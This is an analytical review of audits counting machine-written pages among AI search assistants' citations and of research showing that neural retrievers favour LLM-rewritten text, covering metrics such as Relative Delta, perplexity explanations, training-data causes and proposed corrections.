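Most of the listed domains are niche sites about health or the environment. On 22 of the 35 domains, Pangram flagged every page that the assistants had cited. The audit ranks iere.org first, with 62 flagged pages, but it counts subdomains separately. Together, five subdomains of sustainability-directory.com had 99 flagged pages, which would put that site first.

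Copilot's high share is probably related to this pattern. Its 25 most-cited domains received 15.6% of its citations, compared with 28% to 32% for the other assistants, so it relied more on lesser-known sites. It also drew repeatedly on some machine-written sites, citing 55 flagged pages from iere.org on environmental questions and 33 from biologyinsights.com on health.

In Copilot's answers on politics, factually.co had more flagged pages than any other site, with 21. The four assistants together cited 28 of its pages, and Pangram flagged all of them. In these cases, one AI system was using another's output as evidence on political questions. The site's homepage describes it as an "AI-powered research tool" and includes the caveat that "Accuracy is hard," but someone who sees only a link in Copilot's answer would not know that the site uses AI.

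Flagged pages on large, trusted sites need more careful interpretation. The audit counts pmc.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov as a government site and reports 44 flagged pages there, out of 1,078. That address belongs to PubMed Central, an archive where the US National Institutes of Health hosts journal articles written by researchers around the world. A flag there most likely means that the researchers used a model to draft or polish the article, perhaps because English is not their first language. False positives also matter more when the flagged share is this low. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written papers, about 10 of the 44 would be mistakes.

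Reddit had 61 flagged pages out of 520. Its users write the posts, so a flag might mean that a marketer posted generated text, or that someone asked a chatbot to tidy up an account of their own illness. A Reddit page can also contain a question and many replies from different people, so a single verdict for the page can't show which of them used AI.

The United Nations Development Programme's climate site is an even less clear case. None of its 78 pages got the "Highly Likely AI" label, but 12 were "Likely AI" and 46 "Possibly AI". Its staff may have edited their drafts with a model, or Pangram may be less accurate on polished institutional prose.

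### Graphite's 2025 count

Graphite, the marketing agency that measured the AI share of new articles, has also counted AI-generated articles in search results and assistants' citations. Its study *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* used the first two pages of Google results from June 2025 for 31,493 search terms. Graphite also turned 1,000 of its search terms, across ten categories, into questions for ChatGPT and Perplexity. It kept only English articles and listicles, ran them through Surfer's AI detector, and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector flagged more than half of its text.

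By this measure, AI had generated 14% of the articles in Google's results and 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. Surfer's false positive rate was 4.2%, and its false negative rate was 0.6% on articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. Correcting for those errors lowers the figures to about 10% and 14.5%. But the real false negative rate was probably higher, because edited text is harder to detect.

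Graphite based its conclusion that AI content "does not perform well" on a comparison with new articles, about half of which were AI-generated by then. That comparison is misleading because search results and citations also include older articles. Suppose 36% of the cited articles appeared after ChatGPT's release and AI generated half of those. The AI share of all cited articles would be 18%, even if assistants treated AI-generated and human-written articles alike.

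The Google rankings are better evidence, because they compare articles that all made it into the results. Only 7% of the top-ranked articles were AI-generated, half the average for all positions. Graphite also compared pairs of AI and human articles for the same search term, and the human articles ranked higher on average. Google may not be penalizing AI text itself, since publishers that rely on AI may have newer or less well-linked sites, which would rank lower whoever wrote the articles. The results also varied by subject, with articles that were more than 90% AI making up 4.5% of the results on food and 14.1% of those on productivity.

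### Graphite's 2026 counts

Graphite's later figures are much higher. For *RAG Collapse*, its researchers Druck and Smith (2026) tested pages that ChatGPT cited with GPTZero, which classified 38.9% of those cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% of those cited in June. They needed real citations as a starting point for simulations. They used about 1,000 questions, keeping only those for which ChatGPT searched the web without being told to.

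Of these questions, 843 asked for a comparison of named things, such as restaurants or products. Graphite calls them entity questions. The other 159, which it calls editorial questions, asked for general advice, for example on improving a personal brand. The AI share was much higher for entity questions:

| Pages ChatGPT cited | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity questions | 41.1% | 45.8% |
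| Editorial questions | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 38.9% | 42.7% |

The overall figure rose by 3.8 percentage points, less than the figure for either type of question, because the mix of cited pages changed. Pages cited for editorial questions, which had a lower AI share, grew from about 11% of the sample in January to about 17% in June, as calculated from the percentages. With the June mix in both months, the overall figure would have risen by about 5 points.

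It is less clear how much the share grew between 2025 and 2026. The measured share rose from 18% to 38.9% in about half a year, but Graphite also changed the detector, the types of page and the questions. The editorial questions allow a closer comparison, because Druck and Smith took them from the same set of search terms as the 2025 study. The AI share for these questions in January 2026 was 20.6%, only slightly above the earlier 18%. Much of the apparent increase may therefore come from adding hundreds of product and business comparisons.

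In May 2026, Graphite still used the 2025 result to explain the plateau in new AI articles, although it had already collected the January citations that suggest the opposite, at least for ChatGPT.

### Why the figures for ChatGPT differ so much

In the audit, about 10% of ChatGPT's readable citations were machine-written, roughly a quarter of Graphite's figure for January 2026. The type of question is probably the biggest reason for the difference. Government agencies, scientific journals and Wikipedia all have pages that answer questions about vaccines or sea levels. Few comparable sources cover the best scheduling software, and companies that sell it have a reason to publish lists that include their own products. Search Engine Journal describes a study by the search-data company Ahrefs in which "best X" lists made up nearly 44% of the page types among 26,000 ChatGPT sources. Language models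 can produce these lists cheaply and in large numbers.

In Graphite's January data, the AI share was twice as high for entity questions as for editorial ones, so the type of question matters a lot. The editorial figure, 20.6%, is the better one to compare with the audit. It is still about double ChatGPT's 10%, but personal branding also attracts more marketing content than drug interactions do.

The choice of detector probably explains less. Of the 105 articles from reported AI sites, GPTZero flagged 73 and Pangram 72. Graphite counted GPTZero's "Mixed" verdicts as AI, but counting the audit's "Possibly AI" pages the same way raises its overall share by only 1.4 points. However, nearly all of those 105 articles may have been machine-written, so they are a poor test of how often GPTZero wrongly flags human-written product pages. If it often does, Graphite's figures are too high.

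Timing could account for a few more points. The share of ChatGPT's citations that went to machine-written pages rose by 4.7 points for entity questions and 6.9 for editorial ones between January and June 2026. The companies also keep changing their systems. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) that the company was "constantly refining" its search indexing and ranking.

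*ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that government health, research and regulatory sites recently moved up among ChatGPT's most-cited US sources, while sites that publish explainers moved down. If Allaham and Diakopoulos repeated their audit today with the same questions, they might therefore find fewer machine-written pages cited for health questions.

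None of these counts can show whether assistants prefer machine-written pages, because they leave out the pages that the assistants could have cited instead. Druck and Smith have some evidence on the final step, when the model selects which of its sources to cite. They gave the model pages that ChatGPT had cited for the same question, in random order and without web addresses. It cited 9.4% of the AI-generated pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones, and the difference disappeared once they accounted for page quality. But all of these pages had already made it through ChatGPT's search and selection, so the comparison would miss any preference at those stages.

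## The first finding that retrievers prefer machine-written text

To test whether a retriever prefers machine-written text, researchers need human and machine-written pages that answer the same question equally well. Such pairs are rare on the web, so Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made their own for *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had language models rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, then mixed both versions in one collection. Dense retrievers ranked the rewrites higher than the originals. The team called this preference "source bias", and later studies adopted their method and measure.

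### Two versions of every passage

The team used two collections of human text. SciFact has 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and 300 test claims, and a retriever has to find the abstracts relevant to each claim. NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 test questions that people typed into Google. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rewrote both collections. ChatGPT rewrote only SciFact, because the larger collection would have cost too much. The instruction was just "Please rewrite the following text", and the models never saw the test claims or questions, so they couldn't tailor the rewrites to them.

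Each rewrite inherited the relevance grade of its original, so nobody had to grade the new pages. This works only if the rewrites keep the meaning. To check, three people compared the versions of 50 passages from each collection without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the two versions were equally relevant in every SciFact pair and in 98% of the NQ320K pairs, and equal in quality in 86% and 90% of the pairs, respectively. The quality comparison is weaker evidence because the judges were the authors and their colleagues, and all three agreed on less than half of the SciFact pairs that the majority called equal in quality.

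Retrievers also did about equally well when they searched only the originals or only the rewrites. ANCE, a dense retriever from 2020, scored 38.7 out of 100 on the SciFact originals and 41.0 on the rewrites, measured by NDCG at the first position. Retrievers clearly preferred the rewrites only when they searched both versions together.

### Relative Delta

To measure the preference, the team ranked the mixed collection once and calculated NDCG twice. The human score counts only relevant originals and treats the rewrites as irrelevant. The machine score does the reverse, and both keep the positions from the mixed ranking. Relative Delta is the difference between the two scores divided by their mean:

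$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{human}}-\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}}{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{human}}+\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}\right)}\times100\%$$

A negative Relative Delta means the rewrites rank higher. For ANCE on SciFact, the score at the first position was 15.3 for the originals and 24.7 for Llama 2's rewrites. The difference is −9.4 and the mean is 20.0, so Relative Delta is −47%.

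At the first position, NDCG is the share of claims with a relevant passage on top. ANCE therefore put a relevant original first for 46 of the 300 claims, a relevant rewrite first for 74, and an irrelevant passage first for the other 180. When a relevant passage came first, it was a rewrite 62% of the time, compared with about 50% if ANCE had no preference. The 47% figure therefore doesn't mean that ANCE chose the rewrite 47% more often.

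*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) prints the formula without the ½ in the denominator, but its numbers evidently follow the original definition. The printed formula would give −23.5% for ANCE, while the paper's table has −47.0%. The table also has a value of −117.2%, and the printed formula can't go below −100%.

All four dense retrievers in the 2023 study preferred Llama 2's rewrites on both collections, while BM25 leaned toward the originals:

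| Relative Delta | SciFact, first result | SciFact, top five | NQ320K, first result | NQ320K, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −47.0% | −14.2% | −26.9% | −9.4% |
| BERM | −37.0% | −13.5% | −51.8% | −20.5% |
| TAS-B | −45.3% | −9.7% | −7.1% | −2.4% |
| Contriever | −25.5% | −5.5% | −22.6% | −6.5% |
| BM25 | +23.9% | +6.8% | +16.5% | +8.1% |

The preference is much smaller over the top five results, probably because the two versions of a passage often rank close together. An assistant that gives its model five passages would then include both versions.

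The effect remained when the rewriting model or the prompt changed. With ChatGPT's rewrites of SciFact, the dense retrievers' results ranged from −22% to −33%. The team also tried nine other common prompts, such as requests to paraphrase or condense the text. Of the 36 combinations of prompt and retriever, 35 favored the rewrites and one showed no preference. Two rerankers, MiniLM and monoT5, had results of −42% and −67% on Llama 2's rewrites, even though they started from BM25's top 100 results.

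### Sixteen datasets

The next year, many of the same researchers extended the test to 16 datasets in *Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They had Llama 2 rewrite 15 existing datasets, on subjects from finance to Covid-19, and one new one. The new dataset has 80 questions about events between November 2023 and January 2024, which GPT-4 and Gemini could not answer from memory.

Across eight dense retrievers and two rerankers, Relative Delta averaged −29.7% at the first position. This means roughly that when a relevant passage came first, it was a rewrite about 57% of the time. On average, the models favored the rewrites on 15 of the 16 datasets, including the new one (−39.3%), but not on HotpotQA (+1.9%). Individual results vary widely, and some datasets are small, including one with only 43 test queries.

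Dai and colleagues also concluded that better retrievers are more biased, and reported a correlation of −0.77 between ranking quality and Relative Delta. The averages they published for the ten neural models give a correlation of about −0.62, which could be due to chance with so few models. Their separate test of BERT models in four sizes also supports this conclusion, since the larger models ranked better and preferred the rewrites more.

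### Word-matching retrievers

BM25 can favor an author only through word choice. The 2023 study's results on SciFact were too weak to establish a preference. The +23.9% for Llama 2's rewrites comes from 80 claims where an original ranked first and 63 where a rewrite did, a gap that could easily be chance. With ChatGPT's rewrites, originals and rewrites each ranked first for 73 claims.

BM25 averaged +22.0% in *Cocktail* but preferred the rewrites on five of the 16 datasets. That average may also be largely due to how the researchers prepared the data. For most datasets, they generated one rewrite per passage. For four collections, which supply six of the datasets, they generated several versions and used BERT, an older language model from Google, to filter and merge them to make the test harder. BM25 preferred human text on all six, by an average of 65%, and averaged −4% on the other ten.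 The neural models favored the rewrites in both groups.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, found that the queries better explain BM25's behavior. They had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections and GPT-4 rewrite the queries. With the human queries, BM25 ranked human text higher on all eight collections. With GPT-4's queries, that preference weakened on all eight and reversed slightly on three. On ANTIQUE, a collection of forum answers, the preference for human text fell from 0.366 to 0.014, on a scale where 1 means only human text and −1 only machine text.

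Language models consistently replace some common words with others, such as "important" with "significant". If a model also wrote the query, the query is more likely to contain the model's choice of word. The team proved a version of this for a related retriever, which scores a document by the probability of producing the query's words from it. That retriever's average score is highest when documents use words in the same proportions as queries do. Consistent with this, the match between query words and document words in the experiments predicted BM25's preference with a correlation of 0.95.

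Search-grounded assistants usually write their own queries, so BM25 may favor human-written pages less in an assistant than in a search engine where people type the queries.

Huang and colleagues also object to measuring preference with NDCG because it mixes a document's source with its relevance grade. Ungraded documents can therefore distort the result. Their measure ignores relevance and considers only where documents from each source rank. The paired design reduces the problem, since both versions of a passage always have the same grade.

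### The perplexity explanation

Dense retrievers need a different explanation because they compare meanings. Dai's team noticed in 2023 that the rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals, meaning their wording was more predictable, and suggested that predictable text is easier for retrievers to match. *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) claims that when two texts have the same meaning, predictability itself causes a dense retriever to score one higher than the other.

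They measured perplexity with BERT, which hides each word in turn and predicts it from the rest. For a text *d* of *S* words, the measure is

$$P_d=-\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p(d_s\mid\text{the other words})$$

Strictly, this is the logarithm of perplexity. If BERT gives every word a probability of 0.5, *P* is 0.69, and if it gives every word 0.25, *P* is 1.39. Llama 2's rewrites scored about 0.4 lower than the originals.

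The first test varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Llama 2 rewrote the same passages at six temperatures. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and ANCE gave that text higher scores, with a correlation stronger than −0.8 on each of three datasets. Human judges found the versions almost equally relevant, but they checked only 20 passages at each temperature in each dataset.

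Small differences in meaning could still affect both perplexity and score, so the team ran a second test with a method from economics called instrumental variables. It uses only the part of the difference in perplexity that comes from who wrote the version, a person or Llama 2. The first regression predicts perplexity from the source, and the second predicts the retriever's score from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the result reduces to a ratio:

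$$\hat\beta_2=\frac{\text{mean score of rewrites}-\text{mean score of originals}}{\text{mean perplexity of rewrites}-\text{mean perplexity of originals}}$$

If the rewrites scored 0.2 higher and their perplexity was 0.4 lower, the estimate would be −0.5, meaning that each extra point of perplexity would lower the score by half a point.

The ratio is a causal effect only if rewriting changes the score through perplexity alone, an assumption Wang and colleagues state. But a rewrite also changes vocabulary, tone and sentence structure, and the method would attribute their effects to perplexity. The test can therefore estimate the size of the effect if the explanation is right, but it can't distinguish perplexity from other features of style.

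The estimates also varied by retriever and dataset. Ten of the 18 estimates, one for each pairing of six retrievers with three datasets, were significantly negative: five on web passages, four on Covid-19 papers and one on other scientific papers. The Covid-19 estimates for ANCE and RoBERTa were positive but not significant. Yet both retrievers clearly ranked the rewrites higher on that dataset, so the average effect of perplexity can't explain that preference.

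The theoretical argument starts from how developers build these retrievers. They take a model such as BERT, which has learned to fill in hidden words, and train it further to match questions with passages. The loss in the first task is the text's perplexity, and the loss in the second is the negative of the relevance score. For a relevant question and passage, the team showed that under certain conditions

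$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{retrieval}}}{\partial d}=K\odot\frac{\partial L_{\text{words}}}{\partial d}$$

Here *d* stands for the vectors of the passage's words, every entry of *K* is positive, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A small change in the passage therefore moves both losses in the same direction, so making the words more predictable also raises the relevance score. This would explain why better retrievers might be more biased, since a better grasp of language would both improve their rankings and make them more sensitive to perplexity.

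The proof assumes that the vectors of a question and its relevant passage point in exactly the same direction, and that training for retrieval leaves the model's word prediction intact. It also replaces a standard step in the model with a simpler one and covers only retrievers that average their word vectors. The proof shows how perplexity could affect scores, but real retrievers meet these conditions only approximately. Later evidence also counts against the explanation. Xion and Nejdl found that perplexity agreed with relevance little better than chance, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces the preference to the training data.

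### Correcting the scores

If perplexity raises or lowers scores by a known amount, a search system can subtract its effect. Wang and colleagues call their method Causal Diagnosis and Correction. It estimates the effect from 128 training passages and their rewrites, then adjusts each score when a query arrives:

$$\text{corrected score}=\text{score}-\hat\beta_2P_d$$

Because the estimate is usually negative, less predictable text gains more. If the estimate is −0.5, a human passage with a score of 3.00 and a perplexity of 2.0 gets a corrected score of 4.00. Its rewrite, with a score of 3.15 and a perplexity of 1.6, gets 3.95, so the human passage moves ahead. The system can calculate perplexity in advance because it doesn't depend on the query, and the retriever needs no new training. In the experiments, the correction reordered only the top ten results.

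The team estimated the effect on web passages and applied it to all three datasets. These are some of the results for the top three positions:

| Retriever and dataset | Relative Delta before | After | NDCG before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-B, web passages | −49.2% | −10.0% | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| ANCE, web passages | −21.0% | +35.0% | 69.4 | 67.7 |
| ANCE, Covid-19 papers | −33.6% | −1.9% | 71.0 | 69.9 |
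| BERT, Covid-19 papers | −39.6% | −18.4% | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| ANCE, other scientific papers | −1.6% | +26.3% | 12.7 | 12.3 |

The correction shifted preference toward human text in all 18 combinations and reduced the bias in 13 of them. In the other five it overshot, leaving a larger bias than before, now in favor of human text. Four of these were on the scientific papers, where three of the four retrievers had shown almost no preference before the correction. Ranking quality changed by less than two points in every case except BERT on the Covid-19 papers, where it fell by almost eight.

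Dai's team had proposed a different remedy in 2023, a training penalty applied whenever a retriever scores a rewrite higher than its original. Increasing the penalty shifted the retrievers from preferring rewrites to preferring originals, with little loss of ranking quality on human text. But this requires retraining every retriever and choosing how strong to make the penalty.

It isn't obvious that search systems should make either correction. Wang and colleagues point out that a rewrite may be more coherent and pleasant to read, and ranking it higher could then serve the reader. They argue for correcting mainly because authors have less reason to write if copies outrank their work.

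### What paired rewrites leave out

The paired design isolates style because both versions have the same facts, similar lengths and no publisher attached. Dai and colleagues chose rewriting for this reason in *Cocktail*. A model that writes from the question might produce a more relevant text, which a retriever would be right to rank higher.

Machine-written pages on the web are rarely rewrites of one competing page. They also differ from their competitors in content, length, age and publisher, and any of these differences could outweigh a preference based on style, in either direction. When Chen and Koudas replayed ChatGPT's searches, similarity of meaning explained only a small part of the ranking, so even a strong bias in a dense retriever might have a modest effect on the final list.

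The result also depends on which model rewrites the text. *Cocktail* used only Llama 2. Wang and colleagues compared rewrites of SciFact by different models and found that Relative Delta over the top three results, averaged across six retrievers, was about −14% for Llama 2 and −4% for GPT-4. Both models date from 2023, so these figures may not apply to text from current models.

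## The 2026 experiments that trace the preference to training data

All four dense retrievers in the 2023 study were trained on MS MARCO, a labeled collection of Bing questions, so their preference for rewrites could come from that training rather than from dense retrieval itself. Two papers from 2026 tested this by comparing retrievers before and after training on relevance labels. Both found that such training usually pushes retrievers toward machine-written text, but neither could identify exactly which features of the text the retrievers learn to favor.

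### Before and after MS MARCO

Some dense retrievers learn in two stages. In the first, unsupervised stage, nobody marks which passages answer which questions. Contriever, for example, learns to match pieces of text that come from the same document. In the second, supervised stage, the retriever learns from questions with marked passages. Xion and Nejdl chose four models with usable copies from the end of the first stage (Contriever, E5 and two versions of AugTriever) and compared them with copies that had gone on to train on MS MARCO. They reused the 2023 study's two collections and its measure, Relative Delta, which is negative when the rewrites rank higher. These are the results for the first position:

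| Retriever | SciFact, unsupervised | SciFact, after MS MARCO | NQ320K, unsupervised | NQ320K, after MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9% | −25.5% | +17.7% | −22.6% |
| E5 | −117.2% | −37.7% | +51.0% | −17.2% |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | −11.3% | −75.9% | −95.6% | +7.4% |
| AugTriever All | +8.4% | −71.4% | −91.3% | −5.3% |

Of the eight results from the unsupervised copies, four favored human text and four favored the rewrites. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight favored the rewrites.

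The clearest comparison is between two copies of Contriever, one unsupervised and one trained on MS MARCO. On SciFact, the unsupervised copy ranked a relevant original first for 83 claims and a relevant rewrite first for 68. The MS MARCO copy ranked an original first for 72 and a rewrite first for 93. Either gap alone could be due to chance, but the same reversal appears on the much larger NQ320K, where the unsupervised copy ranked originals first about 1,840 times and rewrites about 1,535 times, while the MS MARCO copy ranked originals first about 2,030 times and rewrites about 2,545 times.

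The other three models are weaker evidence. Xion and Nejdl write that MS MARCO training "consistently" shifts rankings toward machine-written text, but three of the eight results moved the other way, including E5's on SciFact. Their own training runs also made the retrievers less accurate. AugTriever TQGen+ put a relevant passage first for 46% of SciFact claims before training and for under 10% after, so the −75.9% comes from only 9 originals and 20 rewrites. The Contriever result doesn't have this problem because Xion and Nejdl used a publicly released copy trained on MS MARCO, which retrieves better than the unsupervised one.

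They also trained the four unsupervised models on the questions that come with SciFact and NQ320K, once with the original passages and once with Llama 2's rewrites. The questions and labels stayed the same, so only the wording of the passages differed. In all eight comparisons, the retriever trained on the rewrites favored machine-written text more, or human text less, than the one trained on the originals. Contriever on NQ320K went from +96.4% with the original passages to −49.7% with the rewrites. If developers train future retrievers on web pages without checking who wrote them, the growing share of machine-written text could strengthen the preference.

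### A perplexity score from the retriever itself

Wang and colleagues had attributed the preference to perplexity, which they measured with an ordinary BERT model. But training changes a retriever's network, so text that is predictable to BERT may not be predictable to the retriever. Xion and Nejdl therefore took the part of BERT that turns vectors into word predictions and attached it to each retriever. This gave them a perplexity score based on the retriever's own representation of the text.

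For each question, the researchers compared the relevant human passage with its rewrite and checked whether the version with lower perplexity got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the scores, this would happen much more than half the time. It happened close to 50% of the time or less. On SciFact, the rate was 42.2% for unsupervised Contriever and 46.1% for the MS MARCO copy. The second figure is stronger evidence against the perplexity explanation, because the MS MARCO copy did prefer the rewrites.

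The probe could also fail because BERT's word-prediction part was trained on BERT's original vectors. If later training changed those vectors a lot, its predictions may be mostly noise, which would also give agreement of about 50%. The results for unsupervised retrievers are better evidence against the idea that the preference comes from BERT itself. Several of them start from BERT, so if the idea were right, they should favor machine-written text before any training on relevance labels, and they don't consistently do so.

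### Thirteen retrievers on fourteen datasets

The second paper, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, is by the same six researchers as the study of BM25 and query wording. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 of the *Cocktail* datasets.

Their measure, ΔNDSR@5, is the human share of the top five results minus the machine share, with more weight on higher positions:

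$$\Delta\mathrm{NDSR@5}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *s* is +1 if a person wrote the passage at position *i* and −1 if a model did. Suppose a retriever returns three human passages and two machine-written ones in this order:

| Position | Written by | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 1.000 | −1.000 |
| 2 | Person | 0.631 | +0.631 |
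| 3 | Model | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 4 | Person | 0.431 | +0.431 |
| 5 | Person | 0.387 | +0.387 |

The contributions add up to −0.05 and the weights to 2.95, so the result is −0.017. Three of the five passages are human-written, but a machine-written passage comes first, so the ranking very slightly favors machine-written text. The measure runs from −1 (only machine-written text) to +1 (only human-written text), so a value of −0.10 means a weighted split of 55% machine and 45% human.

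Like the measure in the BM25 study, this one ignores relevance. Huang and colleagues had used an invented ranking to show why. In it, human passages take six of the top ten places, including the first two, but nobody has graded those two for relevance. A score that counts only relevant passages is therefore higher for the machine-written text, 0.93 to 0.68. The drawback of ignoring relevance is that useless passages count as much as useful ones.

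The team divided the retrievers into three groups by how they were trained. The relevance-supervised group was trained mainly on labeled questions and passages, such as those in MS MARCO. The general-purpose embedding models were trained on a mixture of tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The unsupervised group was trained without labels.

| Group | Retrievers | Results favoring machine-written text |
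|---|---|---|
| Relevance-supervised | ANCE, TAS-B, coCondenser, RetroMAE, DRAGON | 70 of 70 |
| General-purpose | BGE, BCE, GTE, E5, M3E | 29 of 70 |
| Unsupervised | Contriever, E5 (unsupervised), SimCSE | 16 of 42 |

The supervised retrievers averaged about −0.10, and 61 of their 70 results were statistically significant. The datasets aren't fully independent, since three of them use the same MS MARCO passages, but this overlap can't explain such a large contrast.

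The general-purpose models differ widely. GTE favored machine-written text on 13 datasets, with an average of −0.07, while BCE favored human text on 12, with an average of +0.20. The two 2026 papers also report different results for the finished version of E5, whose training included MS MARCO. In Xion and Nejdl's tests it clearly favored the rewrites on both collections, but in the other paper it favored human text on 10 of 14 datasets. One reason may be that Relative Delta at the first position counts only relevant passages in first place, while ΔNDSR@5 counts everything in the top five. The papers may also have used different releases of the model.

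Differences between groups could come from the models' designs, so the team also trained the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO. On the MS MARCO passages, Contriever went from +0.280 to +0.012, or from a 64% human share to almost exactly half. Averages over all 14 datasets, calculated from the published results, show the same direction for each model:

| Retriever | Average before | Average after | Datasets favoring machine-written text, before | After |
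|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.02 | −0.07 | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| E5 (unsupervised) | −0.02 | −0.11 | 8 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| SimCSE | +0.17 | −0.09 | 1 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

Of the 42 individual results, 34 moved toward machine-written text. In most of the other eight, the retriever started with a strong preference for the rewrites that then weakened, as E5's did on SciFact in Xion and Nejdl's experiment. These retrievers still worked well after training, so this is better evidence than the AugTriever results.

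Length explains part of the preference. Llama 2's rewrites are up to 19% shorter than the originals in most of the collections, and dense retrievers tend to favor short passages. When the team used Qwen2.5 instead to write versions 3% to 45% longer than the originals, the supervised retrievers still favored the machine-written text in 64 of 70 cases, but their average preference shrank by more than half, from about −0.10 to −0.05. The change of model may account for some of that drop.

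### How relevance labels could teach a style

The passages that MS MARCO's editors marked are likely to be clearly written, while the rest of the collection includes all kinds of web text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* compares the two groups on perplexity, measured with Llama 3, and on lexical specificity, which is how rare a passage's typical word is in the collection. The marked passages had lower perplexity and slightly more specific wording than the rest, and machine-written passages differed from human ones in the same two ways.

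The differences were small. Marked passages were 0.21 standard deviations lower in perplexity and 0.05 higher in specificity. If both traits followed a normal distribution, a random marked passage would be more predictable than a random unmarked one 56% of the time, and more specific 51% of the time. The gaps between machine-written and human passages were somewhat larger, at 0.27 and 0.15 standard deviations.

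"Specific" is only partly accurate here, because Huang and colleagues found in their earlier study that models choose rarer words than people do among the 2,000 most common words, but use fewer specialized terms, such as "noncoding". A machine-written passage can therefore score higher on typical word rarity while using fewer technical terms.

Since contrastive training rewards whatever separates marked passages from the others, it can reward these traits too, although they have nothing to do with the question. The team calls such traits artifacts. With unlimited data and a retriever that can learn any scoring rule, the best possible score is

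$$s^*(q,d)=\log\frac{p_{\text{relevant}}(d\mid q)}{p_{\text{non-relevant}}(d\mid q)}+C(q)$$

where the two probabilities say how often training presents passage *d* as relevant or as non-relevant to question *q*, and *C* is the same for every passage. If *m* stands for the passage's meaning and *a* for its artifacts, the logarithm splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{relevant}}(m\mid q)}{p_{\text{non-relevant}}(m\mid q)}+\log\frac{p_{\text{relevant}}(a\mid q,m)}{p_{\text{non-relevant}}(a\mid q,m)}$$

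The second part is the reward for style. Suppose that among training passages with the same meaning, 60% of the relevant ones are fluent, compared with 50% of the non-relevant ones. A fluent passage then gains log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18, and a clumsy one loses 0.22. If two passages had identical content, the fluent one would score 0.40 higher and always rank above the clumsy one.

The result depends on style differing between relevant and non-relevant passages that have the same meaning. The team didn't establish this, because it measured average differences across the whole collection, and those could partly reflect subject matter. For instance, an encyclopedia's account of a disease may be both more useful and more predictable than a forum thread about it.

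### A shared direction in the vectors

Perplexity and word rarity are only two of many possible artifacts, so the team also looked for the pattern in the retrievers' vectors. For each pair of passages, they subtracted the human version's vector from the rewrite's, which shows how rewriting moves a passage in the retriever's vector space. They did the same for MS MARCO questions, taking the vector of the passage marked relevant and subtracting that of a non-relevant passage from BM25's top ten.

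If rewriting moved passages at random, the average differences from separate datasets would point in unrelated directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In 768 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine similarity within 0.11 of zero more than 99% of the time. The rewriting directions from different datasets were far more alike than that, and on most datasets they also pointed partly the same way as the direction from non-relevant to relevant passages. To allow for regularities in real vectors, the team ran 1,000 trials in which it reversed individual human-to-machine differences at random. None of the trials matched the real alignment.

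This pattern holds on average but is a weak guide to any single passage. In the FEVER dataset, the typical difference between a rewrite and its original had a cosine similarity of 0.15 with the dataset's overall direction, so the shared direction made up about 2% of the difference's squared length. For one passage the similarity was −0.22, so rewriting moved it the opposite way.

Another, less worrying interpretation of the alignment is that the shared direction represents clarity, which readers want. This could be true if rewriting made some passages clearer and editors marked passages partly because they were clear.

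### How little perplexity explains

The team then checked whether the two traits predict retrieval scores, using about 57.6 million pairs of questions and passages. For the five supervised retrievers, the correlation with score was between −0.033 and −0.021 for perplexity and between 0.003 and 0.012 for word specificity. All of these correlations are statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so many pairs, but even the strongest corresponds to only about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

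Most of the variation comes from the passages' subject matter, so even a small effect of style could decide between two versions of the same passage. But these correlations don't show that perplexity or word rarity has enough influence to produce the preference. The evidence for the training-data explanation therefore comes mainly from experiments that change the training, and researchers may not yet have measured the traits that matter most.

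### Balancing the negative examples

If the style gap between relevant and non-relevant examples causes the preference, closing the gap should reduce it. The team trained BERT on MS MARCO with different non-relevant examples and kept everything else the same:

| Source of non-relevant examples | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Average NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages for other questions in the batch | −0.024 | 0.475 |
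| The same, plus one difficult unmarked passage per question | −0.099 | 0.493 |
| Difficult unmarked passages only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Marked passages for other questions, chosen by BM25 as difficult | −0.023 | 0.478 |

In the first and last rows, editors had marked every example as a good answer to some question, so the relevant and non-relevant examples had similar styles. The last row, which is the paper's strongest evidence for its explanation, also rules out the difficulty of the examples as the cause of the preference.

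The averages make the remedy look somewhat better than it is, because results in opposite directions cancel out. The size of the preference, regardless of direction, fell by about half over three training runs, from 0.09 to 0.05. On a collection of Covid-19 papers, the preference was still −0.18 with examples from the batch.

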